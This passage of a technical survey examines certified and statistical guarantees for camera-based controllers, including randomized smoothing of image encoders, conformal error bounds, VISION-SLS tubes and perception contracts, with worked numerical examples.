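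The value δ = 0 for the road sign is also an estimate. No two poses on the grid produced the same image, but two poses a hundredth of a millimetre apart surely can. SobolBox, a tool in the verification contest, reports properties as proved from sampled outputs, and its developer calls these results unsound. Samples can support a probabilistic guarantee, such as an error bound fitted to calibration data.

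An assumed constant comes with no numerical value. *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) presents a method for keeping a robot arm in poses where its camera shows a familiar view. The arm has learned a task from demonstrations. The method renders the view from each candidate pose, passes it through the robot's frozen image encoder and scores how close the embedding is to those from the demonstrations. A second score measures whether the goal is in view. A pose is in the safe set if the product of the two scores, h, is high enough, and a recovery controller steers the arm back when it approaches the edge of the set.

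The safety argument requires h to be Lipschitz continuous, and the proof of this starts by assuming that the encoder is too. The encoder's Lipschitz constant measures how far the embedding moves per unit of robot movement, so it depends on how the image is rendered as well as on the network. The network is a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, and plausibly has a finite constant of its own, but Ahmed and colleagues do not compute a value.

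The size of h's Lipschitz constant matters because the method evaluates h only at sampled poses and interpolates between them. If h exceeds the threshold by 0.3 at one pose and its Lipschitz constant is 10 per metre, every pose within 3 centimetres is safe too. If the constant is 1,000 per metre, the safe distance is 0.3 millimetres, and an unsafe region could easily fit between two samples. On a real robot sorting sweets, the recovery controller raised one policy's success rate from 62% to 86%. This is good evidence that the score is useful, but it does not show how dense the samples must be for the guarantee to hold.

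## Certificates obtained by adding random noise

Most current vision encoders are too large for the verification tools of the last section, and retraining them with constrained layers lowers their accuracy. Randomized smoothing avoids both problems. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the unchanged encoder on them and averages the results. This average changes slowly with the input, even if the encoder's own output changes abruptly.

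### Why an average over noise changes slowly

An encoder whose embedding of a single input x is 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise has no finite Lipschitz constant, because the embedding jumps at zero. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to x and average the outputs, we get the probability that the noisy input is at least zero. This probability is Φ(x/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below t. The average rises gradually from 0 to 1, with a steepest slope of about 0.4/σ.

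The same limit holds for every function with values between 0 and 1. The noisy copies of an image x and of an altered image x′ form two overlapping Gaussian distributions. If the images are 0.25 apart and σ is 0.5, the distributions share about 80% of their mass, so the function's averages over them differ by at most 0.2. The overlap depends only on the ratio of the distance to σ, so the limit is the same for any number of pixels and any encoder architecture.

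A sharper bound uses the average itself. If the average at x is p, then for every x′ within distance ε

average at x′ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For p = 0.95 and ε/σ = 0.5, the average at x′ is at least 0.87, a drop of 0.08 instead of 0.2. The worst case is again a step. Among all functions with average p at x, the average falls fastest for one that switches from 1 to 0 at a flat boundary perpendicular to the line from x to x′. Moving from x to x′ carries the cloud ε/σ standard deviations towards that boundary, which gives exactly the right side of the formula.

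### Certified class labels

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used this argument for classifiers. Their smoothed classifier outputs the class that an ordinary classifier returns most often on noisy copies of the image. If the top class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the label cannot change within the radius

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

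With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from these two probabilities alone. *Position* (2025), which questions whether certified robustness makes a model secure, mentions two other derivations, based on differential privacy and Rényi divergence, but reports that the worst-case argument gives the best results.

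On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' method certified 37% of test images at radius 1, with a clean accuracy of 57%. Seven years later, the largest LipNeXt model certified 22.4% at the same radius, with a clean accuracy of 41.0%. But LipNeXt needs only one forward pass per image, while Cohen and colleagues needed 100,000 passes, which took 110 seconds. Each of their certificates also has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and they tested only 500 images.

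The ordinary classifier has to work well on noisy images. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a 224 × 224 colour image has a Euclidean length of about 194, nearly 400 times that of a perturbation of size 0.5. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this noise drowns out the small perturbation. The noise also makes the image unlike those in an ordinary training set, so they trained their classifiers on noisy images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) likewise attributes the poor results of smoothing an ordinary classifier to its sensitivity to Gaussian noise, and studies the alternative of removing the noise before classification.

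### From labels to embeddings

Class probabilities are only one thing that smoothing can bound. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the general principle that it certifies averages of bounded functions. An embedding of unit length is bounded, and Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, prove that its average over the noise has Lipschitz constant

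√(2/π)/σ ≈ 0.8/σ.

The component of the embedding along any direction lies between −1 and 1. This range is twice as wide as before, so the component's average over the noise has slope at most 0.8/σ. Since this holds for every direction, the length of the whole change in the averaged embedding obeys the same bound, regardless of the number of entries.

The bound applies to every image at once and requires no sampling, but it is too weak for the lane-keeping car. Guaranteeing η = 0.05 against perturbations of size 0.25 would require σ = 4, which is four times the full range from black to white.

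Pautov and colleagues use the bound to recognize new classes from a few examples. Each class's prototype is the average embedding of its examples, and a new image gets the label of the nearest prototype. The certified radius is the distance from the smoothed embedding to the boundary between the two nearest prototypes, divided by the Lipschitz constant. Their printed formula for the distance to the boundary divides by the square of the distance between the prototypes, but it should divide by the distance itself. When the prototypes are less than 1 apart, the printed formula gives too large a radius.

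An average is a poor summary if a few noisy copies produce extreme outputs. Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, instead return the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. Suppose a ball of radius R around the centre for x contains more than half of the outputs for every x′ within ε of x. Then the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs for x′ has radius at most R. Since one ball holds more than half of the outputs for x′ and the other at least half, they must share a point, so their centres are at most 2R apart.

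This method works for unbounded outputs and for almost any measure of distance, including cosine distance with a larger constant. In practice, Kumar and Goldstein return the sample with the smallest median distance to the others, which raises the bound to 3R. They certified a face detector's bounding boxes. For perturbations up to size 0.5 and noise half as large, the typical certificate guaranteed an overlap of at least 80% between the boxes before and after the attack. The disadvantage is that R has to be large enough to cover at least half of the noisy outputs even when ε is almost zero. A certificate of η = 0.05 therefore requires half of the noisy embeddings to lie within 0.017 of the returned one.

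*Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (2021) combines the two kinds of certificate. Center smoothing bounds how far the encoder's output moves, and the smoothed classifier that reads this output has a certified radius. If the bound is smaller than the radius, the label stays the same. This comparison serves the same purpose for a class label as the product Kη does for a continuous output.

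### Feature-Space Smoothing

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, compare the smoothed embedding of the attacked image with the original embedding of the clean one. Let f be an encoder with unit-length embeddings and f̂ its average over Gaussian noise. Their guarantee depends on how well the original encoder copes with noise, which they measure by

Ŝ = ½ · (1 + average cosine similarity between f(x + noise) and f(x)).

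This score has nothing to do with the measured error slope, for which an earlier section used the same symbol. It is 1 if noise never changes the embedding. If Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) is greater than ε/σ, then for every x′ within distance ε of x

cos(f̂(x′), f(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) − ε/σ) − 1.

The proof gives each image a score between 0 and 1, equal to ½(1 + the cosine similarity between its embedding and the clean embedding f(x)). The average score over noisy copies of x is Ŝ, so by the sharper bound the average over noisy copies of x′ is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) − ε/σ). The cosine similarity of unit vectors is their dot product, and averaging dot products with a fixed vector gives the dot product with the average. Doubling the average score for x′ and subtracting 1 therefore gives the dot product of f̂(x′) with f(x). An average of unit vectors has length at most 1, so dividing a positive dot product by that length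 to get the cosine similarity cannot decrease it.

If Ŝ = 0.95, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, then Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645 and the bound is 2Φ(1.145) − 1, or about 0.75. The similarity stays above 0.5 up to a radius of 0.5 × (1.645 − 0.674), or about 0.49. Even at ε = 0 the bound is only 0.9, because smoothing moves the embedding away from the original.

A constant encoder has Ŝ = 1 and an infinite radius, so the threshold of 0.5 means little without a separation requirement. If two unrelated photographs have a similarity of 0.5, a certificate at that level does not distinguish them.

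### Results for three frozen encoders

Xia and colleagues tested CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, three encoders trained to match photographs with captions. They left the encoders' weights unchanged but added two small networks. A denoiser with about 10 million parameters cleans each noisy image before it enters the encoder, and a mapper then corrects the embedding. Both networks are trained to produce embeddings close to those the encoder gives for clean images, which discourages them from giving every image the same embedding.

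The training set had 5,000 ImageNet photographs from 50 classes, and the test set had 2,500 others from the same classes. For every test image, Xia and colleagues estimated Ŝ from 10,000 noisy copies. They then attacked the protected encoders with APGD, a method that uses the network's gradients to search for the perturbation that lowers the similarity most. For σ = 0.5, the table gives the percentage of images whose similarity provably stays above 0.5 and the percentage whose similarity stayed above 0.5 under attack.

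| Encoder | Average radius, encoder alone | Average radius with denoiser and mapper | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Under attack at 0.5 | Under attack at 2 | Under attack at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 94.3% | 37.2% | 100% | 98.0% | 5.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 98.1% | 56.4% | 100% | 97.0% | 2.4% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 74.0% | 22.0% | 92.2% | 30.2% | 0.2% |

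The two added networks account for most of the certified radius. An image whose certified radius equals CLIP's average of 0.455 has an average similarity of about 0.89 under noise. The improvement is large for an encoder whose weights stay fixed, though nobody has shown that it holds for photographs outside the 50 classes.

CLIP's embeddings survived attacks of size 2 almost untouched, although less than 1% of them have a certificate at 0.75. Part of this gap exists because the certificate is conservative, since it assumes the worst function consistent with Ŝ. The attack may also be too weak. At size 8, 79.8% of CLIP's embeddings survived the simpler PGD attack, compared with 5.4% under APGD. An attack better than APGD might also lower the figures at size 2.

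Xia and colleagues also put the smoothed encoders into LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16 grey levels. Under the strongest attack, the smoothed encoder raised classification accuracy from 3.8% to 87.2%, while two encoders trained to resist attacks reached 24.8% and 29.0%. Doubling the limit to 32 grey levels reduced accuracy with the smoothed encoder to 35.2%.

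The certificate cannot explain this success, because a change of 16 grey levels in every value of a 224 × 224 image has a Euclidean size of 24, about fifty times the certified radii. The attacked embeddings had an average similarity of only 0.60 to the clean ones, so LLaVA could evidently still name the object after the embedding had moved far, a tolerance that a head measuring a continuous offset does not have.

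### From the embedding to classes and captions

A bound on cosine similarity can certify a decision that depends on which of several fixed vectors is closest to the embedding. Suppose the embedding has similarity a to the winning vector and b to a rival, and the two vectors have similarity ρ to each other. The closest point on the boundary between them has a similarity to the embedding of

γ = √(1 − (a − b)² / (2(1 − ρ))).

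The decision does not change as long as the certified similarity exceeds γ for every rival. If the embedding coincides with its own class prototype and the rival is at a right angle to it, the boundary is 45 degrees away and γ is 0.71. With captions, the boundary is much closer. For a = 0.30, b = 0.25 and ρ = 0.6, it is about three degrees away and γ is 0.998, so there is no certificate unless Ŝ exceeds 0.9992.

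In classification among 50 ImageNet classes, protected CLIP has a certified accuracy of 72.6% at radius 0.5 and an average radius of 0.82, compared with 73.3% and 0.83 for ordinary randomized smoothing of the classifier. When SigLIP 2 searches the captions of 5,000 COCO photographs, it ranks a correct caption first for 67.7% of images, but the best certified figure at radius 0.25 is 29.2%.

The larger classification radii probably come from a higher Ŝ. For classification, Xia and colleagues smooth the output of a small head trained on the 50 classes, and noise seems to disturb this output less than the general embedding. If so, the classification certificate covers the encoder together with that head, and another head would need its own certificate. Xia and colleagues instead explain the radii by the fact that a class ranking can survive a noticeable change in the embedding. That can't be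 the whole explanation, because the ranking requires a similarity γ above 0.5 for nearly all classes. An image with γ below 0.5 has no class boundary within 60 degrees, so two such images from different classes must be at least 120 degrees apart, and at most three directions can all be that far from each other.

The same geometry casts doubt on some of the caption results. With thousands of captions, γ is above 0.5 for practically every image, so an image with a caption certificate at radius 0.5 must also have an embedding certificate at that radius. At σ = 0.25, Xia and colleagues report caption certificates at radius 0.5 for 16.0% of the COCO images with SigLIP 2. In their ImageNet test with the same encoder and noise, they certified 0.0% of embeddings at that radius. The two tests use different photographs, but such a large discrepancy needs an explanation, which they do not give.

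### How large a certified perturbation is

A perturbation of Euclidean size 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each value by 0.0013 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a third of one grey level, which is too small for an 8-bit image file to store. Xia and colleagues do not specify the resolution or pixel scale, so these figures assume the usual ones. At 384 × 384, another common resolution, the change would be a fifth of a grey level.

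The same radius of 0.5 allows larger changes to fewer pixel values, such as 127 grey levels in one value or about 13 in each of a hundred. These figures are half those that Cohen and colleagues give for radius 1. A raindrop on the lens or a sticker on the road would alter thousands of values by more than 13 levels, and the one-pixel shift of a sharp edge described earlier changes the image by about fifty times the radius.

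Higher resolution allows a larger certified radius but does not protect against larger visible changes. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images remain recognizable under stronger noise, which permits a larger noise standard deviation σ and therefore a larger radius. Doubling the width and height lets σ double, because averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. But the Euclidean size of a given visible change also doubles, so the certified change per pixel stays the same.

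These certificates protect mainly against an attacker who can slightly alter the digital image between the camera and the encoder. Cohen and colleagues suspect that other kinds of noise would give guarantees for other sets of perturbations. Xia and colleagues leave changes in an image's content to future work. For a car, adding noise to the camera's position and angle would be more useful than adding it to the pixels.

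### Sampling in a control loop

Nobody can compute the average over all possible noise exactly, so every certificate depends on an estimate. The careful method replaces the estimated probability or score with a lower confidence limit. Xia and colleagues do this for their baseline, ordinary smoothing, but compute their own radii from the plain estimate of Ŝ. For an estimate of 0.95 from 10,000 noisy copies, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower limit of 0.931 with 99.9% confidence, which reduces the radius in the worked example from 0.49 to 0.41. For the same estimate from only 8 copies, the number used in the LLaVA tests, the lower limit is 0.29, which is too low to give a certificate.

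The number of samples limits the radius that can be certified, even when every sample gets the same label. With 100,000 noisy copies, the largest radius that Cohen and colleagues can certify with 99.9% confidence is about 3.8σ, although the true radius may be infinite. Confidence is easier to increase than the radius. With Hoeffding's inequality, reducing the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a hundred million takes only 2.7 times as many samples. At the lower rate, a car that certifies thirty frames a second would be unlikely to produce even one invalid certificate in an hour.

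The greater difficulty is time, since the car has 33 milliseconds per frame at thirty frames a second. Each additional noisy copy took LLaVA about 56 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, so 10,000 copies would take about nine minutes. Smaller networks are much faster. Pautov and colleagues certified an image with 1,000 samples in 0.044 seconds, using an encoder with four convolutional layers. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling for classifiers with a calculation on the class probabilities, and reports speedups of up to 494 times on small onboard computers. The same factor would reduce LLaVA's nine minutes to about a second.

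An engineer could compute certificates in advance on test frames and use only a few noisy copies of each frame while driving. The car would then steer by a rough estimate of the smoothed embedding, but the theorem covers only the exact average. If that average has length 0.9, the mean of 8 unit-length embeddings typically differs from it by √(0.19/8), or about 0.15. This error is three times the whole allowance of η = 0.05 in the lane-keeping loop, though only part of it would affect a head that uses only a few directions of the embedding. With 750 copies, the typical error is 0.016.

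A smoothed classifier may also abstain when the vote is too close. With 100 copies per image, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of images. At that rate, a car's camera would lose three to four frames per second. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can make the classifier abstain often, even within the certified radius. A car therefore needs a fallback for every missing measurement.

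### Why the guarantee does not yet reach a steering command

The cosine bound extends to a continuous output, because unit vectors with similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart. For the similarity of 0.75 in the worked example, the distance is 0.71. With a head of K = 2 metres per unit, the estimate of the car's offset could then be wrong by 1.4 metres, while the closed-loop condition allowed 10 centimetres. Meeting that limit at ε = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 would require a score Ŝ of about 0.9999, so heavy noise would have to leave the embedding almost unchanged.

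Part of the 1.4 metres comes from comparing a smoothed embedding with an unsmoothed one. If the engineer trains the head on smoothed embeddings, only the difference between f̂(x′) and f̂(x) matters, and the Lipschitz bound of Pautov and colleagues limits this difference to 0.4. The possible error is then 80 centimetres, which is still eight times too large.

Smoothing the reported offset itself looks more promising. Kumar and Goldstein mention earlier work that certifies the median output of a regression model. For a perturbation of size ε, the median over noisy copies of x′ must lie between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) quantiles of the outputs for noisy copies of x. With ε = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the offsets reported for noisy copies of a frame are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, the median can shift by at most 10 centimetres,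 which just meets the closed-loop limit. The calculation requires neither K nor a bound on the embedding, but it certifies only one output of one head. It also covers only the same small pixel changes as before, about a sixth of a grey level per value.

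## Error bounds fitted to data, and trials of the controllers built on them

Certificates for an encoder cover every perturbation in a set, but the set is usually tiny, such as changes of a third of a grey level per pixel. An engineer can instead measure the perception system's errors on calibration data, fit a bound to them and design the controller for that bound. This works for an encoder of any size, and it covers rain and glare if the calibration images contain them. The engineer measures only the quantities that the controller uses, so no bound on the whole embedding is needed. But the guarantee is statistical, and it depends on how closely the calibration data resemble the images the machine later records.

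### Conformal prediction

Suppose the lane-keeping car's perception errors on nine calibration frames are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12 and 20 centimetres. The engineer wants a bound that the error on the next frame respects with probability at least 1 − α, where α is 0.2. Conformal prediction sorts the n errors and takes the one in position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Here k is 8, so the bound is 12 centimetres.

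If the new frame comes from the same source as the other nine, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It exceeds the eighth-smallest calibration error only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a 20% probability. This holds for any network and any shape of error distribution, as long as the ten errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Higher confidence requires more data. For α = 0.001, k is larger than n unless there are at least 999 calibration frames.

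The 80% is a probability over the choice of both the calibration frames and the new frame. With nine calibration frames, there is a 7% chance that the bound will cover fewer than 60% of later frames. With 999, the share covered has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. The 80% is also an average over situations, so if a fifth of all frames show bends, the bound could fail on all of those and still reach 80% by holding on the rest.

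The guarantee applies to a single frame. To cover a whole drive, the engineer can use the largest error from each drive as one calibration value. Nine drives then give a bound on the largest error in a tenth.

### How the controller breaks the assumption

Suppose a human driver collects the calibration frames along the lane centre, where the error never exceeds 5 centimetres. As in the earlier examples, the maximum error grows by 20 centimetres per metre from the centre. To pass a parked lorry, the car must later follow a path 30 centimetres off centre, plus a safety margin equal to the error bound. With a 5-centimetre margin, the path is 35 centimetres off centre, where the error can reach 12 centimetres. The bound fails, even though it was correct for the calibration frames, because the controller took the car to positions those frames did not include.

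Recalibrating on the new path gives a margin of 12 centimetres, which moves the path to 42 centimetres off centre, where the error can reach 13.4 centimetres. Further rounds bring the margin closer to 13.75 centimetres, but each margin is slightly too small for the path it produces. If the error slope were 1 or more, the margin would never settle. Dean and colleagues' condition on error slope and closed-loop gain rules out the same kind of runaway growth.

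One remedy is to finalize the controller first and calibrate the error bound on complete runs of it. New runs under the same conditions are then exchangeable with the calibration runs, but any later change to the controller invalidates the bound.

Another is to allow for a limited change in the data. If no event's probability differs by more than d between calibration and use, the bound still holds with probability at least 1 − α − d. For α = 0.1 and d = 0.05, that is 85%. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies a robust form of conformal prediction to planning in changed environments. Such an allowance doesn't help in the lorry example, because the car passes through positions that never occurred in the calibration data, so d is 1.

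The engineer can also make the bound independent of the path by recording, for each of several calibration environments, the largest error over all states that the machine could occupy. The resulting bound holds for every path through a new environment from the same population, whatever the controller does. The largest error can be much larger than a typical one, so the controller has to be more cautious. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) claims this kind of robustness for its conformal guarantee on robot navigation. According to the paper, the guarantee covers perception and planning together in new environments and tolerates both closed-loop shifts and changes to the planner's parameters.

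Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023) reported a 93% safety rate for a conformal controller on a one-tenth-scale race car that estimated its position and heading from 64 laser measurements. In *VISION-SLS*, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained their own method on data from the same code and reached a 100% safety rate, but they do not state the number of runs in this comparison. A conformal method permits a chosen share of failures, so the difference may partly reflect that choice.

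### From a camera image to three numbers

Leeman and colleagues pass a colour image of 512 × 512 pixels, or 786,432 numbers, through DINOv2, a large general-purpose image encoder. A small network p then reduces the resulting embedding z to a few numbers, three for a car. They also learn a matrix C during training that predicts these numbers from the true state x, so that p(z) ≈ Cx.

If training only minimized the mismatch between p(z) and Cx, it could set both to zero for every image, which would again give a constant encoder. The loss therefore also rewards observability, the ability to recover the state from a sequence of observations. The method computes how a small change in the state would alter the predicted observations over the next several steps. It then finds the unit-size change that alters them least and rewards increasing that change's effect, which is zero for a constant encoder.

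Using several steps also reveals speed, which a single frame does not show. The column for speed in the car's learned matrix is zero, but two cars at different speeds soon reach different positions. The rest of the matrix is, up to rounding, a rotation of the car's two position coordinates and its heading, so the three numbers it produces separate different positions and headings as well as the original coordinates do.

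The mismatch is larger in some places than in others, so the method fits a bound b(x) that varies with the state. Let rᵢ be the largest entry of the mismatch, ignoring signs, for calibration image i. The bound is a polynomial that minimizes

Σ b(xᵢ) + μ · Σ ξᵢ, subject to b(xᵢ) ≥ rᵢ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0,

plus a penalty on large coefficients. The slack variables ξᵢ let some images lie above the bound, since otherwise a single outlier could raise it over a wide area.

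The weight μ determines how many images lie above the bound. Raising the whole polynomial by a small amount t adds t to the objective for every image and subtracts μt for every image above the bound. Ignoring the penalty, the two changes cancel when about 1/μ of the images lie above it. With μ = 100, for example, about 1% of the calibration images lie above the bound.

Leeman and colleagues tested the bound on 500 random states in a simulated car park. It covered 91.4% of them with 50 calibration images, 97.4% with 250, and 99% with 500. Using 1,500 images did not improve coverage further.

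### Keeping every predicted trajectory inside the constraints

The controller follows a planned path and corrects it according to how far the reduced observations differ from their predicted values. Suppose the errors in three earlier observations move the car's present position by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 times their size. If b is 10 centimetres for all three, the position can be off by at most 10 centimetres, so the plan must stay at least that much further from every obstacle. If something hides the car from the camera during the first observation and b rises to 40 centimetres there, the margin becomes 20 + 3 + 2 = 25 centimetres. In general, the plan has to satisfy

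planned value + Σ (size of the effect of error j) · b(planned state at step j) + (the same sum for outside disturbances) ≤ limit

for every constraint at every step. These sums define a tube around the plan, and if the bounds hold, the machine never leaves the tube.

The correction gains are hard to choose directly because the margins depend on them in a complicated way. System level synthesis, the SLS in VISION-SLS, instead treats the factors 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as the unknowns and recovers the gains afterwards. This makes the search convex for a fixed plan and linear dynamics. Dean and colleagues used the same idea, but their condition multiplies one worst-case error by one gain, whereas in VISION-SLS each error has its own bound and its own effect.

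The method can also choose a path with smaller margins. In the simulated car park, an almost opaque patch covers the middle of the overhead camera's view, so the method plans a route around it, where the camera locates the car more accurately.

### Simulated and real trials

Leeman and colleagues compared the method with two simpler controllers. The first plans as if every observation were exact. The second favors paths with good visibility but keeps no safety margin. Each controller ran 50 times from each of 15 initial states, for a total of 750 runs per system. The table gives the percentage of runs that violated a constraint.

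| System | Sensor | Full method | Trusts its estimates | No safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point moving between light and dark areas | simulated position measurements | 0% | 9.87% | 12.27% |
| Car | overhead camera | 1.6% | 6.53% | 55.87% |
| Quadrotor | onboard camera | 0% | 0% | 92.8% |
| Humanoid robot | joint angles and body pose | 0% | 0% | 98% |

For the car, these percentages are 12, 49 and 419 runs. The margins matter, because the controller without them failed in most runs on three of the four systems. The 750 runs are weaker evidence than 750 independent trials would be, because they share 15 starting states and, for the car, a single scene.

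The quadrotor results show little difference between the full method and the simpler controller, which treats its estimates as correct. Both completed every run, and their weighted measures of tube size were 3,120 and 3,130. One sentence in the accompanying text says the simpler controller hit obstacles, but the table and a later sentence contradict this.

The humanoid trial used a robot with 59 state variables and no camera. The robot performed a simulated 0.6-second backflip, modelled only while it was off the ground. Because the bound on measurement error was the same everywhere, no path allowed more accurate measurements than another, and the two controllers with margins were identical. The trial shows that the method can handle many state variables, though the computation took more than three hours.

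For the hardware test, Leeman and colleagues trained the small network on 1,096 images with known positions and used a constant error bound of 0.05, which covered 99.8% of observations along the route. A TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, used its onboard camera to drive to a goal in an office three times. It stayed inside the computed tube in all three runs, but three successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63% at 95% confidence.

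This bound applies to the reduced numbers, not to the robot's position. Inverting the TurtleBot's learned matrix shows that errors of 0.05 in all three numbers could correspond to a sideways error of 33 centimetres in a single frame. The matrix is much further from a rotation than the car's matrix is, so it compresses some differences in position. Combining several frames can reduce the error, but a small bound in a reduced space needs the same check for separation as one on an embedding.

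### Why violations remain despite the guarantee

The car is guaranteed to violate no constraint if the error bound holds at every step. The fitted bound missed 1% of randomly chosen states. A run has 30 steps, so if misses were independent, about 26% of runs would contain at least one. Most misses would cause no violation, because the margin allows for all errors taking their worst values together. Misses alone could therefore plausibly explain the 1.6% failure rate, but Leeman and colleagues do not analyse the 12 violations.

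The implementation also omits a term that the theorem requires, a bound on the error from approximating the machine's motion with a linear model around the plan. Leeman and colleagues leave it out for simplicity, on the grounds that the tubes gave 100% constraint satisfaction in practice, but the car violated constraints. The car's motion depends on the sine and cosine of its heading, so the linear model is not exact. However, the quadrotor and the humanoid are also nonlinear, and neither violated a constraint. A test with the term restored could show whether omitting it matters.

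### Perception contracts

Fitted bounds can also specify what a perception system must achieve. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Luca Carlone of MIT points out that the control module uses well-established technology but acts on perception results that nobody guarantees. A perception contract addresses this by assigning to each true state x a set M(x) of acceptable perceived values. It has two conditions:

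- Conformance: in every state and every allowed environment, the perceived value lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the machine meets its requirement whenever perception returns values in M(x), even the worst ones.

In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues require the machine to stay in a set of safe states. In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) require it to approach a target region. They prove this with a Lyapunov function V, which must decrease everywhere outside the target for every perceived value in M(x).

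For the lane-keeping car, we can work out the largest acceptable set by hand. Suppose the offset p shrinks at a rate g times the reported offset p + e, where e is the perception error, and let V = p²/2. Then V changes at the rate −g·p·(p + e), which is negative whenever |e| is smaller than |p|. The error can therefore be almost a metre when the car is 1 metre from the centre, but must be less than 10 centimetres when the car is 10 centimetres away. If the error is at most 5 centimetres plus 20% of the offset, V falls until the car is 6.25 centimetres from the centre.

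When the contract depends on a camera, an algorithm has to find it from data:

1. Draw random states and environments, and record what the perception system returns for each.
2. Fit the centre of M(x) by ordinary regression.
3. Fit its radius by quantile regression, so that a chosen share of the samples lies inside. The slack in the polynomial bound of Leeman and colleagues has the same effect.
4. Divide the states into small cells and use CROWN, the linear relaxation method, to check that V falls in every cell outside the target.
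5. If the check fails, remove some environments and start again.

The result is a contract together with an operating design domain, the set of conditions in which the proof applies.

### Automated landing

Li, Ji and colleagues apply the method to a simulated aircraft that approaches a runway over 2.3 kilometres at 10 metres per second. A neural network finds key points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position. One set of images varies in brightness and sun angle. Another, built from Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, varies in brightness and amount of snow. The algorithm found a contract and an operating domain for both sets.

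The target is to stay within 3.6 metres of the planned path, but the theorem guarantees only that the aircraft eventually gets within that distance. The condition requires V to fall by at least 0.001 per second. For an aircraft 3.7 metres off the path with the correct orientation, V is 6.85 and has to fall to 6.48 to meet the target. At the minimum rate this takes about six minutes, while the whole approach lasts less than four. The aircraft probably converges much faster, but a useful guarantee would have to include a time limit.

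*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the forerunner of this study, required the aircraft to stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway, which sets a limit at each point of the approach. The team aimed for 90% conformance and drew 40,000 samples. After 12 rounds of removing environments, 92.4% of the samples lay inside the contract. The team then simulated 30 landings in the accepted conditions, and all 30 met the requirement. Of 10 landings under rejected conditions, 8 violated it, so most of the rejections were not overly cautious.

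The accepted domain has an irregular shape. At nearly normal brightness, the system failed when the sun was at an angle of 0.25 to 0.4 radians, because glare hid the key points. In much dimmer surroundings, sun at the same angle provided enough light for the system to work. An engineer who varied one condition at a time could easily miss this interaction.

The theorem requires 100% conformance, but the 30 safe landings produced 410 violations of the contract in about 30,000 observations, or about 14 per landing. So the proof did not fully cover a typical landing, and one of the 30 left the computed set of reachable states. The good results suggest that the aircraft can tolerate occasional bad estimates, but the contract does not include a limit on their number, in total or in a row. Li, Yang and colleagues lowered the conformance target to 70% in a second case study, of a racing drone, because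 its perception system was so sensitive.

The 90% figure is also less well supported than it seems. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a set chosen before the samples are drawn, but the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples that it counts. Counting fresh samples would fix this. The 30 landings provided fresh samples, and 98.6% of those observations fell inside the contract, though the mix of states was different.

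### Gaussian-process bounds

In *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022) compute a set of likely true states from each perceived state, whereas a perception contract goes from the true state to the perceived one. They model the perception error with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. Fitting it to samples gives an expected error and a standard deviation for every perceived state.

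The uncertainty comes from not knowing the systematic error exactly and from the scatter of individual samples around it. Suppose that before any measurement the systematic error at some perceived offset has a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, and that samples scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The total standard deviation is then about 32 centimetres. Four samples at that offset reduce it to 11 centimetres, and a hundred reduce it to 10. More data cannot remove the remaining scatter, which arises because different true states can produce the same perceived state. A second Gaussian process estimates how this scatter varies from place to place.

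The output is an ellipsoid that contains the true state with high probability. A neural network controller acts on the centre of the ellipsoid and is trained together with a control barrier function that must allow for the uncertainty in the state. If training fails, the algorithm collects more samples and tries again. It cannot succeed if perception gives very different states the same output, as a constant encoder does. In that case it returns a list of the perceived states that prevent a solution, which the engineer can use to decide what to improve. Sun, Musavi and colleagues tested the approach on three simulated systems, including camera-based lane keeping in CARLA, and found that choosing the samples adaptively reduced the number needed.

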